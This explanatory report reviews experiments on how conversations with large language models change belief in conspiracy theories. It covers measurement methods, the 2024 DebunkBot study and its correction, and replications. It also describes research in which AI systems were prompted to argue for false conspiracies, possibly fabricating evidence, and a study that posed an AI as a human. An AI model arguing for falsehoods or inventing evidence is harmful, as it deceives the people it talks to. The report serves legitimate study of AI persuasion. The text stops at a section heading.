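# Lasting belief change from conversations with AI, for true and for false claims

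## How belief change from an AI conversation is measured

Psychologists measure how a conversation affects a belief by asking a person to rate the belief before and after the conversation. In recent years they have used this method to study conversations with AI. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, reported that talking with an AI for about eight minutes reduced belief in conspiracy theories by roughly a fifth, and that the reduction lasted at least two months. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had AI systems argue both for and against conspiracy theories, and found that belief could also rise. It therefore matters whether AI is equally effective in both directions and whether both kinds of change last.

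The AI in these experiments is a large language model, the kind of program that ChatGPT runs on. It has been trained on an enormous body of text to write a fitting continuation of any text it receives. Before a conversation starts, the researchers give the model written instructions, called a system prompt, that set its task and manner. Participants normally can't see these instructions. The model may refuse an instruction to argue for a false claim because of its guardrails, which are the training and settings a developer uses to make a model decline some requests.

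### The conversation, step by step

In the 2024 experiment, which set the pattern for later ones, each participant described, in their own words, "a significant conspiracy theory that you find credible and compelling", and then the evidence that had led them to it. The theory a participant names is the focal belief. A language model condensed the description into one sentence, and the participant rated their confidence that the sentence was true from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true). This number is the belief rating. Using one fixed sentence keeps the participant from rating slightly different claims before and after the conversation.

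Software then assigned each participant at random to a condition. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, including in age, politics and stubbornness, so a sizeable gap between their later ratings can be attributed to the conversations. Researchers use the system prompt to instruct the AI to argue against the focal belief in a debunking condition, or for it in a promoting condition (called "bunking" in the papers). The 2024 prompt also included the participant's theory, stated reasons and belief rating, so the AI could answer that person's evidence from its first message. Participants knew they were talking to an AI. After three rounds of exchange, they rated the same sentence again.

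Some participants in the 2024 research instead had a control conversation unrelated to any conspiracy, about the American medical system, whether dogs are better than cats, or their own experiences with firefighters. This comparison is needed because ratings can change without any persuasion. People may think harder when they answer a question a second time. Also, the research admitted only people with ratings above 50, a group that will include some who happened to answer a little high that day and whose ratings then drift back down. The researchers therefore subtract the change in the control group from the change in the treatment group. Belief in the control groups fell only slightly, by 1.04% in the first study and 2.94% in the second.

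The 2026 experiments had no control group, which Costello and colleagues justified by pointing to how little control participants' beliefs had changed in earlier studies. That is reasonable for showing that belief rises or falls, but a little less safe for comparing the two directions. If ratings would fall by one point without any persuasion, the debunking AI's effect would be overestimated by one point, the promoting AI's effect would be underestimated by one point, and the difference between them would be off by two.

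Studies also differ in whom they include. In 2026 the researchers asked each participant for a theory they were unsure about, used a language model to check that the written description showed ambivalence, and kept only people who rated their belief strictly between 25 and 75. If they had instead tested whether an AI could lower belief among believers and raise it among sceptics, they would have been comparing two different sorts of people. Starting near the middle also leaves room on the scale in both directions, since a person at 90 can fall by 90 points but rise by only 10. The results therefore apply much less to people who are already sure than to the undecided.

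A follow-up is a new belief rating taken days, weeks or months later, with no further treatment in between. The 2024 experiment had two, at ten days and at two months. Follow-ups show whether a change lasts. They also help address the concern that participants who have just heard an AI argue against a belief can guess what the researchers hope to see and adjust their ratings to match, since a rating that is still lower two months later is harder to explain that way. Costello and colleagues cite evidence that such guessing is not a serious problem in online experiments.

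### Points, percentages and standard deviations

Researchers report the same change in several units, which are easy to confuse. Suppose a group of believers has an average belief rating of 65 before the conversation, 52 straight after it and 55 two months later. Their ratings before the conversation have a standard deviation of 20, meaning roughly that a typical member's rating is 20 points from the average.

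| Measure (invented example) | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Change in points | 65 − 52 | 13 points |
| Change as a share of starting belief | 13 ÷ 65 | 20% |
| Change in standard deviations | 13 ÷ 20 | 0.65 |
| Durability at two months | (65 − 55) ÷ 13 | 77% |

Durability here means the share of the immediate change that is still present at a follow-up.

A fall of 20% takes this group from 65 to 52, which still leans very slightly towards "true". A fall of 20 points would have taken it to 45, which leans towards "false". The two falls are equal only for a group that starts at 100. Percentages also make a rise look larger than the fall it reverses. If an AI raised the same group from 52 back to 65, belief would rise by 25%, although the change is the same 13 points, because the starting figure is smaller. Points are therefore the clearest unit for comparing debunking with promoting.

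Researchers can compare studies that use different scales by expressing belief change in standard deviations. The usual measure is Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Hedges' *g* adds a correction for small samples, which makes almost no difference in groups of several hundred. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, warns that one name can refer to different calculations. A version called *d*<sub>z</sub> divides by the standard deviation of the individual changes instead of the ratings. If the invented group's ratings had a standard deviation of 20 both times, and the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.8, the changes would have a standard deviation of about 12.6. The same 13-point change would then give a *d*<sub>z</sub> of 1.03, compared with a *d* of 0.65. The 2026 paper contains both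 kinds of figure.

Textbooks often label a *d* of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Lakens calls these values arbitrary, and notes that an intervention that reliably reduced suicide would matter a great deal even at 0.1. The size of *d* also depends on how much participants' ratings vary. The 2026 studies admitted only people near the middle of the scale, so their starting ratings had a standard deviation of only about 11 points, according to the published figures. A change of 13 points would be more than one standard deviation in that sample. An effect can therefore look very large compared with those in other persuasion research partly because the researchers chose participants with similar starting ratings.

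### Why conspiracy theories

*What Are Conspiracy Theories?* (Douglas and Sutton, 2023) defines a conspiracy theory as the belief that two or more people or groups have secretly worked together to bring something about, and that their plot matters to the public although most people do not know of it or accept that it happened. By this definition, the belief that Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, secretly planned the attacks of September 11, 2001 is a conspiracy theory, but the belief that al-Qaeda secretly planned them is not, because the public generally accepts it.

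The definition doesn't require a conspiracy theory to be false, though some people use the term only for theories that are false or improbable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories* gives Watergate as a case where the choice matters. Watergate counts as a conspiracy theory if the term means any explanation that involves a conspiracy, but not if it is reserved for explanations less probable than their rivals. Douglas and Sutton describe conspiracy theories as "epistemically risky". A secret plot leaves less evidence than a public decision, and the more people it involves and the longer it runs, the more likely it is that someone would have revealed it. As a class, conspiracy theories are therefore more likely to be false than other beliefs, though any single one may be true.

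Persuasion researchers like to study conspiracy theories because belief in them seems hard to change. Many people believe these theories, and they have a reputation for surviving any amount of contrary evidence. Two believers in the same theory may also have quite different reasons for believing it, so an AI can tailor its arguments to each person.

Conspiracy beliefs have a reputation for resisting evidence partly because they are thought to serve psychological needs. Douglas, Sutton and Cichocka (2017), in *The Psychology of Conspiracy Theories*, sort the motives behind these beliefs into epistemic ones (wanting to understand events and be certain about them), existential ones (wanting to feel safe and in control) and social ones (wanting to think well of oneself and one's group). If a belief serves needs like these, the argument goes, a person has reasons to keep it that are unrelated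 to evidence, so they will discount whatever counts against it and facts won't change their mind.

The first half of this argument has better support than the second. Douglas and colleagues found little sign that conspiracy theories satisfy the needs that attract people to them, and exposure to the theories seems if anything to leave people feeling less in control. Albath, Greifeneder and colleagues (2024) later followed people over time in *Does Lower Psychological Need Satisfaction Foster Conspiracy Belief?*, using four yearly surveys of New Zealanders with 55,269 respondents in all. People whose needs were less satisfied tended to believe more in conspiracies. But when a person's sense of control or belonging fell, their conspiracy belief rose only slightly afterward, and when their sense that life had meaning increased, their conspiracy belief also rose afterward, which is the opposite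 of what the theory predicts.

In 2024, Costello and colleagues suggested a different reason for the poor record of debunking, which is that believers may never have been given a good answer to their own evidence. Earlier attempts had mostly used one standard rebuttal for everybody, and a committed believer often knows more details about the theory than the person trying to correct them. The two explanations predict different results when believers do get a good answer. If needs hold the belief in place, the answer should change it little, and any change should soon fade. A large, lasting drop in belief would count heavily against that strong form of the needs account, though needs could still help explain why people take up such beliefs.

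Lasting change would also be unusual because belief in conspiracy theories ordinarily changes very little. Albath and colleagues cite a study that surveyed the same people monthly, seven times, and found an intraclass correlation of 0.91. This means that about nine tenths of the variation in answers came from differences between people, and the rest from changes in each person's answers from month to month.

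The researchers want to know whether an AI can persuade people of falsehoods, and they use conspiracy theories as a stand-in because nearly all of the ones people name are false. In the 2026 experiments, an automated fact-check rated 91% of the focal beliefs as false and 2% as true, with the rest in between. The proxy is fairly good, but it means the AI is almost always disputing a claim when it argues for the truth and supporting one when it argues for a falsehood. If the AI is more persuasive in one of these roles, it is hard to tell whether truth made the difference or whether people find it easier to drop an idea than to adopt one (or the reverse). Conspiracy theories also differ from most other falsehoods in that people defending them can explain away missing evidence as part of the cover-up.

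There is some evidence that conspiracy beliefs respond much like everyday ones. *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks* tested milder treatments, in which a chatbot asked partial believers about their reasons and doubts without supplying any facts, or writing tasks had people reflect by themselves. Belief fell a little on a scale from 0 to 10. Reflection lowered belief in everyday statements, such as one about the health benefits of spicy food, about as much as belief in conspiracy theories. The study also cautions that agreeing with a conspiracy theory in a survey does not make someone a devoted believer, which applies to any belief measured this way. Some of the beliefs that change in these experiments may have been weakly held from the start.

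### Whether truth should have an advantage

Costello and colleagues (2026) set out two competing predictions about what happens when an AI may argue for either side. On one view, people are less gullible than their reputation suggests and respond more to strong arguments than to weak ones. A true claim usually has more good evidence behind it, so an AI arguing for the truth has better material and should change people's beliefs more. The hypothesis that it does, or that its effects last longer, is called the truth advantage.

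The other view is that the appearance of evidence persuades people, because they cannot check the names, dates and measurements in a confident paragraph during the conversation. A model can produce that appearance for either side. An AI with permission to lie might even persuade better than an honest one, because it can invent exactly the document or witness that would support its argument.

A lot depends on whether people can tell real evidence from invented evidence in the five or ten minutes a conversation takes, so the wording of the system prompt matters a great deal. If the prompt lets the AI fabricate evidence and debunking false claims still changes beliefs more than promoting them does, people can probably tell the difference to some extent. If promoting works just as well, they probably can't, and any protection has to come from the model or from what happens afterwards, since a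 person who couldn't check a claim during the conversation may look it up the next day.

"Just as well" can mean several things, and a result in one sense does not settle the others. Researchers most often compare the average shift, in points, towards whichever side the AI argued. But an average shift of ten points could mean that everybody moved by ten, or that one person in five moved by fifty and the rest didn't move. So researchers also compare the share of large shifts, for which the 2026 paper uses a threshold of 40 points. Willingness to repeat the claim in public needs its own measure, because a person may come to suspect that a theory is true and still not want to post it under their own name. The 2026 researchers asked people to write a mock social media post and say how likely they would be to share it.

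Durability is the hardest aspect of belief change to compare between debunking and promoting false claims. Researchers can debunk a false belief and ask the participant about it again two months later, but it is much harder to justify sending people home believing something false. In the 2026 experiments, everyone in the promoting condition first read that the AI might have lied to them and then had a corrective conversation with a second AI, which rebutted the false claims. The correction protects participants, but because it removes the false belief, a follow-up can't measure how long that belief would have lasted.

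## The 2024 experiment that reduced conspiracy beliefs

If people keep believing conspiracy theories because nobody has properly answered the evidence they cite, an AI that does answer it should change their minds. Costello and colleagues tested this in early 2024 in two studies of Americans who believed a conspiracy theory, using GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's most advanced language model.

The paper originally reported on 2,190 believers. The researchers later found errors in how they had screened participants and merged data files, and they deposited corrected data in September 2026. In *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) now include 2,044 people in the main analyses. They still find that belief fell by about 20% and that the reduction was present two months later. Apart from the corrected sample sizes, the detailed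 results below are from the original paper.

### Who took part and what the model received

Study 1 ran in January 2024 with people who answer online surveys for pay, selected by quotas to match the American population on age, gender, race and ethnicity. Participants first rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories, such as that the British royal family had Princess Diana killed, or that Coca-Cola switched to a worse recipe to raise demand for the old one. They then each described a theory of their own choosing. The researchers kept people if GPT-4 Turbo classed the description as a conspiracy theory, if they agreed that the model had summarised it accurately, and if they rated it above the midpoint of the scale. According to the paper, 72% of 1,055 people passed.

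That was more than earlier surveys had suggested, and the researchers wondered whether the list of 15 theories had led people to report beliefs they didn't already hold. For Study 2, in February and March, they dropped the list and asked whether people found any theory about secret plans compelling. They also blocked pasting so that participants couldn't paste in answers written by a chatbot. About 65% still named a theory they believed. The most common subjects across the two studies were the assassination of John F. Kennedy, hidden evidence of aliens, COVID-19 and the attacks of September 11.

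Software assigned about 60% of participants to the debunking condition and the rest to a control conversation. In the system prompt, the researchers instructed GPT-4 Turbo to "very effectively persuade" the person to stop believing the theory, using simple language and arguments based on the person's own reasoning. They entered the participant's written reasons as the first message.

The model could not search the internet, so its facts came from its training. The researchers set no limit on the length of its answers, which often ran to hundreds of words with headings and lists. Participants watched a loading screen while the model wrote each answer, then saw it all at once. This helps explain why three rounds could take eight minutes.

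### An example conversation

One participant thought the moon landings were faked. They argued that radiation in the Van Allen belts around the Earth would have killed the astronauts, and that no other country had managed a landing since, although China surely had the money. Other doubters pointed to the way the American flag moves in the footage or the absence of stars in the sky. A leaflet about the flag would not have answered this participant's argument about radiation, but GPT-4 Turbo could start with that argument.

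The researchers also released a public version of the chatbot, called DebunkBot, with nearly the same instructions. In *Debunkbot Analysis*, Dollman (2025) described using it to discuss the theory that the virus behind COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory, which is still in dispute. Dollman cited the Wuhan Institute of Virology's closeness to the start of the outbreak as the reason. The AI's first message welcomed Dollman's openness to other perspectives and agreed that it was natural to question such a coincidence. Its second message acknowledged Dollman's points about trust in large organisations and bias among scientists, and its third praised Dollman's candour about how institutions work.

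About three quarters of the way through, Dollman felt the conversation was getting nowhere and asked for the piece of evidence most damaging to the leak theory. The answer was the most convincing thing the AI had written so far. Dollman concluded that the chatbot was too reactive because it answered the believer's points one after another instead of leading with its best evidence. Its friendliness also resembled customer service, which Dollman suspected some believers would find patronising.

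In DebunkBot conversations, the AI usually writes more than 400 words at a time and the visitor fewer than 50. Many visitors end with little more than "thanks" or "bye". Some people in the original experiment were much warmer. One who had believed in the Illuminati, a secret society that supposedly runs the world, told the AI it was the first to give "a response that made real, logical, sense".

### How far belief fell

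| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants after screening (corrected) | 748 | 1,346 |
| Average starting belief rating, debunking condition | 83.6 | 80.7 |
| Fall in debunking condition | 21.4% | 19.4% |
| Fall in control condition | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| Extra fall caused by debunking | 16.8 points | 12.3 points |
| Follow-ups | 10 days, 2 months | None |

The corrected samples add up to 2,094, of whom 2,044 gave a belief rating both before and after the conversation.

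In both studies, the average rating in the debunking condition ended at about 65, a large drop for an eight-minute conversation but still between "uncertain" and "probably true". In Study 1, 27.4% of people in the debunking condition finished below the midpoint, compared with 2.4% of the control group. MIT Sloan's *Can AI talk us out of conspiracy theories?* (2024), the press release for the paper, said about one in four participants had "disavowed" the theory. That is too strong, since someone who went from 55 to 45 would be included in that figure.

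The headline figure of 20% also slightly overstates the effect, because it includes the fall in belief that would have happened without the debunking. Excluding that part, belief fell by about 20% of its starting rating in Study 1 but 15% in Study 2.

Even 15% is a lot for this field. In *Generative AI as a tool for truth*, a commentary that Science published alongside the paper, Bago and Bonnefon (2024) compared the result with treatments that encourage analytical thinking, which had lowered conspiracy beliefs by one to six points. The comparison somewhat overstates the AI's advantage, because Costello and colleagues admitted only believers, whose belief had more room to fall, while many earlier experiments tested people whether or not they believed the theory.

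To examine how the AI persuaded people, the researchers had GPT-4 Turbo classify its own conversations afterwards. It classified 83% of them as making extensive use of evidence-based alternative explanations, with much less reliance on building rapport or addressing psychological needs. The researchers did not check these classifications systematically and warn that they may be wrong. *Just the facts*, a later experiment with 1,297 participants, is a better guide to which persuasive techniques matter, because it varied features of the conversation experimentally.

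### Ten days and two months later

Only Study 1 included follow-ups, so the claim that the effect lasts depends on that study, which also had the larger immediate effect. Average belief in the debunking condition fell by about 18 points immediately after the conversation. It had changed from that new level by about 0.6 points after ten days and by 0.03 points after two months, and the 95% confidence interval for the two-month change extends a little over two points in each direction. Nearly all of the reduction therefore lasted, and a loss of more than about an eighth of it is unlikely among the people who answered the follow-up.

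About 16% of participants did not answer the follow-up at ten days, and about 32% did not answer at two months. If people whose old belief had returned were more likely to drop out, the effect would look more durable than it was. Dropout was almost the same in the debunking and control conditions (32.1% and 31.1% at two months), and in the debunking condition those who dropped out had started with about the same belief ratings as those who stayed. This suggests that the people who dropped out were not unusual to begin with, but it can't rule out that their old belief returned.

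The researchers therefore recalculated the effect on the assumption that everyone missing had returned to their starting rating, and still found a reduction of 12.7 points. The paper describes the missing group in this calculation as 14% of participants, which does not match the dropout at two months. But a rougher calculation using the two-month dropout gives a similar result. If the 68% who returned kept an effect of 16.8 points and the other 32% kept none, the average effect would still be about 11 points. Dropout could have hidden some fading, but it is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

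Whether a false belief that an AI had talked someone into would last as long is a separate matter, which these follow-ups can't settle.

### People with strong beliefs

The effect did not depend much on the subject. The conversation significantly lowered belief in 11 of the 12 types of theory that at least 1% of participants named. Belief that fraud decided the 2020 American presidential election fell by 10.6 points more than in the control group, and belief in conspiracy theories about COVID-19 by 11.8 points more.

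Personal commitment mattered more. In Study 2 the researchers asked participants to rate, from 0 to 8, how important the theory was to their beliefs or understanding of the world. Among people who chose 8, the effect was only 5.8 points, with a confidence interval from 0.3 to 11.4. It was 9.1 points among people in the top tenth for belief in the 15 well-known theories, who believed nearly all of them. People who trusted AI or public institutions less also changed less, though the estimated effect was a reduction in every subgroup the researchers examined.

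The results count against the idea that psychological needs make conspiracy beliefs nearly immune to evidence. Evidence reduced belief even among committed believers, and the reduction had not faded two months later. Psychological needs may still make some beliefs harder to change, since the beliefs most central to people's worldviews changed least, and such beliefs presumably serve a need. The average participant also finished well above the midpoint of the belief scale, so other causes could explain the belief that remained.

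### Other theories and intentions

The researchers tested whether the effect spread to other conspiracy beliefs by having participants in Study 1 rate the 15 well-known theories again, excluding any that matched the focal belief. Average belief in the rest fell by 3.1 points in the debunking condition and rose by 1.6 in the control condition. Two months later, the average in the debunking condition was still 2.5 points below where it had started.

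Most participants already disbelieved many of the 15 theories, so those ratings could not fall much. In the treatment group, ratings of theories that a participant had initially believed fell by 9.4 points. The control group's ratings of such theories also fell, by 3.3 points, although that group heard no argument against any conspiracy theory. The difference between the two groups was 5.3 points at the two-month follow-up. People in the treatment group seem to have learned something more general than a rebuttal of one theory, perhaps coming to think less of conspiracy theories as explanations.

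In Study 2, after the debunking conversation, people were more inclined to ignore or unfollow social media accounts that promoted their theory, and to ignore or argue with people who believed it. Both differences were about 0.4 standard deviations. Willingness to join a protest in support of the theory fell slightly, but the change could have been due to chance, and few people had wanted to protest beforehand.

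These are stated intentions, which people do not always carry out. The researchers also tried to measure something closer to an action by having GPT-4 Turbo write a petition against each participant's theory and asking the participant to sign it. But many of the petitions did not oppose the theory. Someone who thought the government was hiding aliens, for example, got a petition for more government transparency about aliens. When the researchers had other people judge 404 of the petitions, a majority of judges saw opposition to the theory in only 49% of them, and the researchers dropped the measure.

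### True conspiracies and false statements by the AI

GPT-4 Turbo had instructions in its system prompt to argue against whatever theory the participant named, even if it was true. A few people in Study 2 named real conspiracies, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret programme of mind-control experiments. Their belief in these conspiracies rose by 6.5 points relative to the control group.

The results for true theories are too imprecise to show that people resist arguments against the truth. They came from 1.2% of participants, fewer than 20 people, and the confidence interval runs from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52. The paper also reports a significant difference of 20.6 points between the effects on true and other theories, with an interval only about 25 points wide. The difference between two separate effects can't be known more precisely than the less certain of them, so the two calculations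 must make different assumptions, and the reported difference deserves little weight.

The AI seems to have been more persuasive when the facts supported its arguments. GPT-4 Turbo had rated the plausibility of each theory on a five-point scale. Belief in the least plausible theories, which 30% of participants named, fell by 16.3 points. Belief in theories one step below the most plausible, a mixture of true statements and fairly innocuous conspiracies, fell by 5.5 points, which could have been chance. Belief in the more plausible theories may have fallen less because participants recognised weak arguments, or because the model argued less forcefully or said that the conspiracy was real.

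Dollman's experience suggests that the model did not always hold back. Using a version of DebunkBot for beliefs that go against expert opinion, Dollman proposed that very-low-carbohydrate ketogenic diets have health benefits beyond making people eat less, and gave this a 55% chance of being true. The AI argued as though Dollman were certain of something absurd. An AI instructed to debunk can push someone away from a reasonable position that they hold with reasonable doubt, and this would have counted as a success in the experiment if the claim had been classed as a conspiracy theory.

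To check whether GPT-4 Turbo had persuaded people with true statements, the researchers hired a professional fact-checker to examine all 128 claims it made in a set of example conversations covering the 11 main subjects. The fact-checker rated 127 as true, one as misleading and none as false, and found no political bias. These conversations were a small selection from well over a thousand debunking conversations. Even if the claims were a random sample, finding none false among 128 would still be compatible with a false-claim rate of up to about 2%. The fact-check makes it very unlikely that the AI succeeded by inventing evidence, but it can't show that invented evidence would have worked less well. In 2026, Costello and colleagues tested that directly by allowing models to lie.

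### The expression of concern and the correction

Carnegie Mellon University's *DebunkBot uses AI to make belief in conspiracy theories crumble* (2026) announced in February that the paper would receive the top honour of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which publishes *Science*. In June 2026, *Science* attached an expression of concern to the paper, a notice that warns readers of possible problems while a journal investigates.

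Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* describes two faults. The analysis code applied the screening rules differently from how the paper described them, and an error in merging files wrongly added rows to the public dataset. These faults made it hard for others to reproduce some of the paper's exact numbers. The researchers reported the problems to Science themselves and supplied corrected code and results. By their account, the corrected results match the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size.

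The accepted manuscript shows signs of the problem. For Study 1, it gives the sample as 774, but its exclusions leave 753 people. For Study 2, it gives the sample as 1,553, but its breakdown by gender adds up to 1,407. That is 90.6% of 1,553, which matches the share of participants who said the model had summarised their theory accurately. The 1,553 therefore probably includes people whom the paper describes as excluded.

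The correction reduced the sample in the main analyses from 2,190 people to 2,044, a loss of about 7%. Suppose belief had fallen by 16 points on average in the original sample, and the correction had only removed people. For the average fall to shrink to 10 points, belief would have had to fall by about 100 points, the full length of the scale, in each person removed. It is therefore unsurprising that the headline result survived, although wrongly merged rows can do other kinds of damage and this estimate is no substitute for a proper recalculation. The original paper also reported slightly larger effects under a stricter definition of a conspiracy theory, which kept only the 1,696 cases on which four versions of the automated screening agreed.

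The corrected archive includes a record of each screening step and a table showing which attempt the researchers kept when someone took part more than once. Its abstract repeats the original conclusions about strong believers, spillover and intentions. As of early December 2026, Science does not appear to have published a final correction or lifted the expression of concern. Until it does, the exact effect sizes are provisional, though there is little reason to doubt that the effect exists.

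### Evidence from other people

Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the original paper's results in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College. These experiments don't depend on the faulty dataset, and they test whether other researchers get the same results, which a recalculation by the original researchers can't do. Retraction Watch gives no sample sizes or effects for them, so they are better evidence that the effect is real than of how big it is.

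Dollman's analysis covers people who came to the DebunkBot website on their own, many after reading about the study in the news. Of those who finished and let researchers use their answers, 61% became less certain of their theory, 17% became more certain and 23% did not change. There was no control group, so some of the fall may have occurred because high ratings tend to drift down anyway. But 6% of visitors rated their theory at 0 both before and after, so they could not have become less certain.

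Participants in the original experiment may have told the researchers what they wanted to hear. The two-month follow-up only partly addresses this worry, because people can remember their earlier rating and repeat it to seem consistent. The volunteers who used DebunkBot had less reason to be polite. They weren't paid, and the website invited them to test their beliefs against an AI and see whether they would change their minds, which Dollman thought made holding firm feel like winning. Most of them still reported being less certain. Politeness may have enlarged the effect in the paid studies, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

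Another worry is that people who take surveys for a living are unusually attentive and used to changing their answers. Costello and colleagues ran another study through Lucid, a supplier whose respondents mostly do commercial surveys and pay less attention. Only 211 of the 901 people who entered passed the attention checks, and 101 remained after further screening. Their average belief fell 11 points, from 88. This study also had no control group, and the attention checks had removed the people who differed most from those in the main studies.

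DebunkBot's visitors are unrepresentative in another way. They were 89% white, 68% were Democrats or leaned Democratic, and more of them had a doctorate than had only a high school diploma. It is encouraging that belief fell in such different groups, but everyone in them had agreed to talk to the AI. About a third of the website's users refused to let researchers use their data, and Dollman points out that researchers would most want to study people this suspicious. The 2024 paper also leaves open whether the method would work on people active in conspiracy groups or outside the United States.

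Bago and Bonnefon think the main obstacle to using the method is getting believers to take part. People who distrust scientific institutions are unlikely to volunteer for a conversation that scientists designed to change their minds. Costello and colleagues had suggested showing AI-written summaries to people who search for conspiracy theories, or having AI accounts reply to conspiracy posts on social media. Bago and Bonnefon object that a short summary would lose the length and personal detail that seem to make the conversations work, and that people would find uninvited replies intrusive and block the accounts. They think friends and relatives have a better chance, either by coaxing a believer into trying the AI or by using its facts and calm manner in their own arguments.

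They also doubt that the method would work equally well on every false belief. The AI has plenty of specific evidence to answer when someone has thought hard about a theory, but very little when they have picked up a health myth without much thought. When a new conspiracy theory appears within hours of an assassination attempt, a model that relies on its training may have no information about the event. GPT-4 Turbo could not search the web in these studies. Models that can are less limited, but in the first hours there may be few reliable facts for them to find.

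## Repeats of the debunking experiment: what works and on which beliefs

The 2024 experiment showed that a conversation with GPT-4 Turbo can lower belief in a conspiracy theory, but it did not show which part of the conversation caused the drop. The AI supplied facts, stayed polite and wrote at length, and participants knew they were talking to a machine with no obvious stake. Researchers have since varied these features and tried the method on beliefs that ought to be harder to change, including antisemitic conspiracy theories and theories about events only a few days old.

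### Which part of the conversation changes minds

In *Just the facts*, by the same team as the 2024 experiment, 1,297 people each had one of eight versions of the conversation with GPT-4. Some versions tested an idea that the psychologist Annie Duke had suggested in a newspaper column, that an AI may not provoke believers into defending their identity as a human opponent would. Costello told Nautilus, a science magazine, that the researchers decided to test this idea because they kept hearing it after the original paper came out. They told some participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, and asked others to debate it. Belief still fell in these versions, even though an AI that is openly trying to win an argument no longer looks neutral.

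The researchers also changed the AI's instructions. In one version it offered factual information without otherwise trying to persuade, and in another it kept its answers concise. Belief fell in both, so the effect doesn't seem to require clever rhetoric or long messages that wear people down. The effect disappeared only when the researchers told the AI to persuade people without presenting counterevidence, though it could still be friendly or appeal to their feelings.

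With eight versions, each had only about 160 people, if the groups were of similar size. If individual changes in belief had a standard deviation of about 20 points, the difference between any two versions would have a margin of error of four or five points. The experiment is therefore good at showing that evidence matters a great deal, but it could miss smaller effects from other factors, such as debating the AI making the conversation a few points more or less effective.

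Two other results support the main one. Only reasoning-based persuasive tactics could statistically account for the fall in belief, and participants who felt persuaded overwhelmingly credited the AI's rational, evidence-focused approach. Both results are weaker evidence than the comparison between versions, partly because people are often poor judges of why they changed their minds. People who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking, roughly a willingness to consider evidence against their own views, also changed their beliefs more.

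The questioning chatbot in *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks* seems to be a counterexample, since it lowered belief without stating any facts. But its effect did not differ significantly from that of writing tasks in which people reflected alone. The chatbot's method comes from street epistemology, in which a questioner explores how someone came to believe something instead of arguing. The idea draws on research showing that people overestimate how well they can explain things and become less confident when they try.

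The contradiction is smaller than it looks. The researchers admitted only people who rated their theory from 6 to 9 out of 10, which excluded anyone who was certain. They also measured the change from before to after each task rather than the difference from an untreated group, so part of the fall may be the downward drift that occurs in any group chosen for high ratings. The questions had no significant effect on the most conspiratorial participants, or on those who said the accuracy of their view was extremely important to them. The 2024 conversations, which did use facts, lowered belief even among committed believers, though by less than among others.

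### Whether it matters who seems to be talking

If facts are what change people's beliefs, they should also work when they appear to come from a person. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tested this with 955 people in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, argued against each participant's belief for two rounds. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to an expert, and varied whether the model wrote in a human-like style. About half discussed a conspiracy theory. The rest, who had not named one, discussed some other belief that most experts would reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim.

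Belief in conspiracy theories fell by 10 points and belief in the other claims by 5. Neither the label nor the style made a significant difference. The study had no control conversation, so a point or two of each fall might have happened anyway, but this doesn't affect the comparison between labels. The smaller fall for other claims fits Bago and Bonnefon's expectation that the AI would have less material to work with when people have not thought much about a belief. But the people who discussed those claims were also a different group, who had not named a conspiracy theory.

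Boissin and colleagues calculated that their data were about 518,000 times more probable under a model in which label and style made no difference than under one that allowed for their effects. This is decent but not overwhelming evidence that the label doesn't matter, because the larger model has six extra terms, for label, style and their combinations with each other and with the type of belief, and the calculation penalises it for each one. Spread evenly over the six terms, the evidence is about nine to one against each.

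The researchers also never said outright that the expert was human. In their closing comments, 45% of the people in the expert group wrote as if they had been talking to a person, and 21% suspected an AI. The rest wrote too little to tell. Leaving out those who suspected an AI did not change the result.

Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), an independent team in the Netherlands and Germany, got a different result in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*. They recruited 554 people in the United States and Britain who had negative attitudes to COVID-19 vaccines and believed a conspiracy theory about the pandemic. They expected an AI to do better than a human, because people might feel less judged by it and less inclined to argue back. Claude Sonnet 4, made by Anthropic, held all the conversations. For the group told they were talking to a human, the researchers invented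 a communication student, a journalist and a social worker in training. They made the deception more believable with backstories, delayed replies and spelling mistakes, and ran the experiment only during office hours. A second copy of the model rewrote the messages in both groups to sound human, so the groups differed in what participants thought they were talking to, not in how the messages were written.

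Belief fell by 7.1 points with the AI label and by 12.9 points with the human label, and rose by 0.8 points in the control group. In the AI-label group 12% of people ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 18% in the human-label group and fewer than 1% of controls. Participants who knew they were talking to an AI found it less neutral and more of a threat to their freedom to decide for themselves. But they gave these ratings after the conversation, so some may have called the AI biased because they had just resisted its argument.

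Some of the gap between the labels may come from whom Ballot and colleagues excluded. They removed 87 people who doubted that they had been talking to a human, which left 182 in the human-label group, but the AI-label group had no equivalent check. People who see through a deception may be harder to persuade. If those 87 had not changed their beliefs at all, the average fall for the whole human-label group would have been 8.8 points, less than two points more than in the AI-label group. That assumption is extreme, and the people removed resembled the others in starting belief, age and education. Still, the true advantage of the human label is probably smaller than the published one.

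The researchers think that people may care more about health than about most conspiracy theories, which would make them warier of a machine's advice, and that public attitudes to AI may have worsened since the earlier study. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* also suggests that people's view of the AI can matter. The stronger of two treatments that made the AI seem politically biased reduced its perceived persuasiveness by about 0.3 standard deviations and made people less willing to use an AI to challenge their opinions again.

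The experiments gave conflicting results on whether debunking works less well when it appears to come from an AI. But neither Boissin's team nor Ballot's found that it works better, so the method can't depend on people thinking of AI as impartial.

### Why false "facts" might work too

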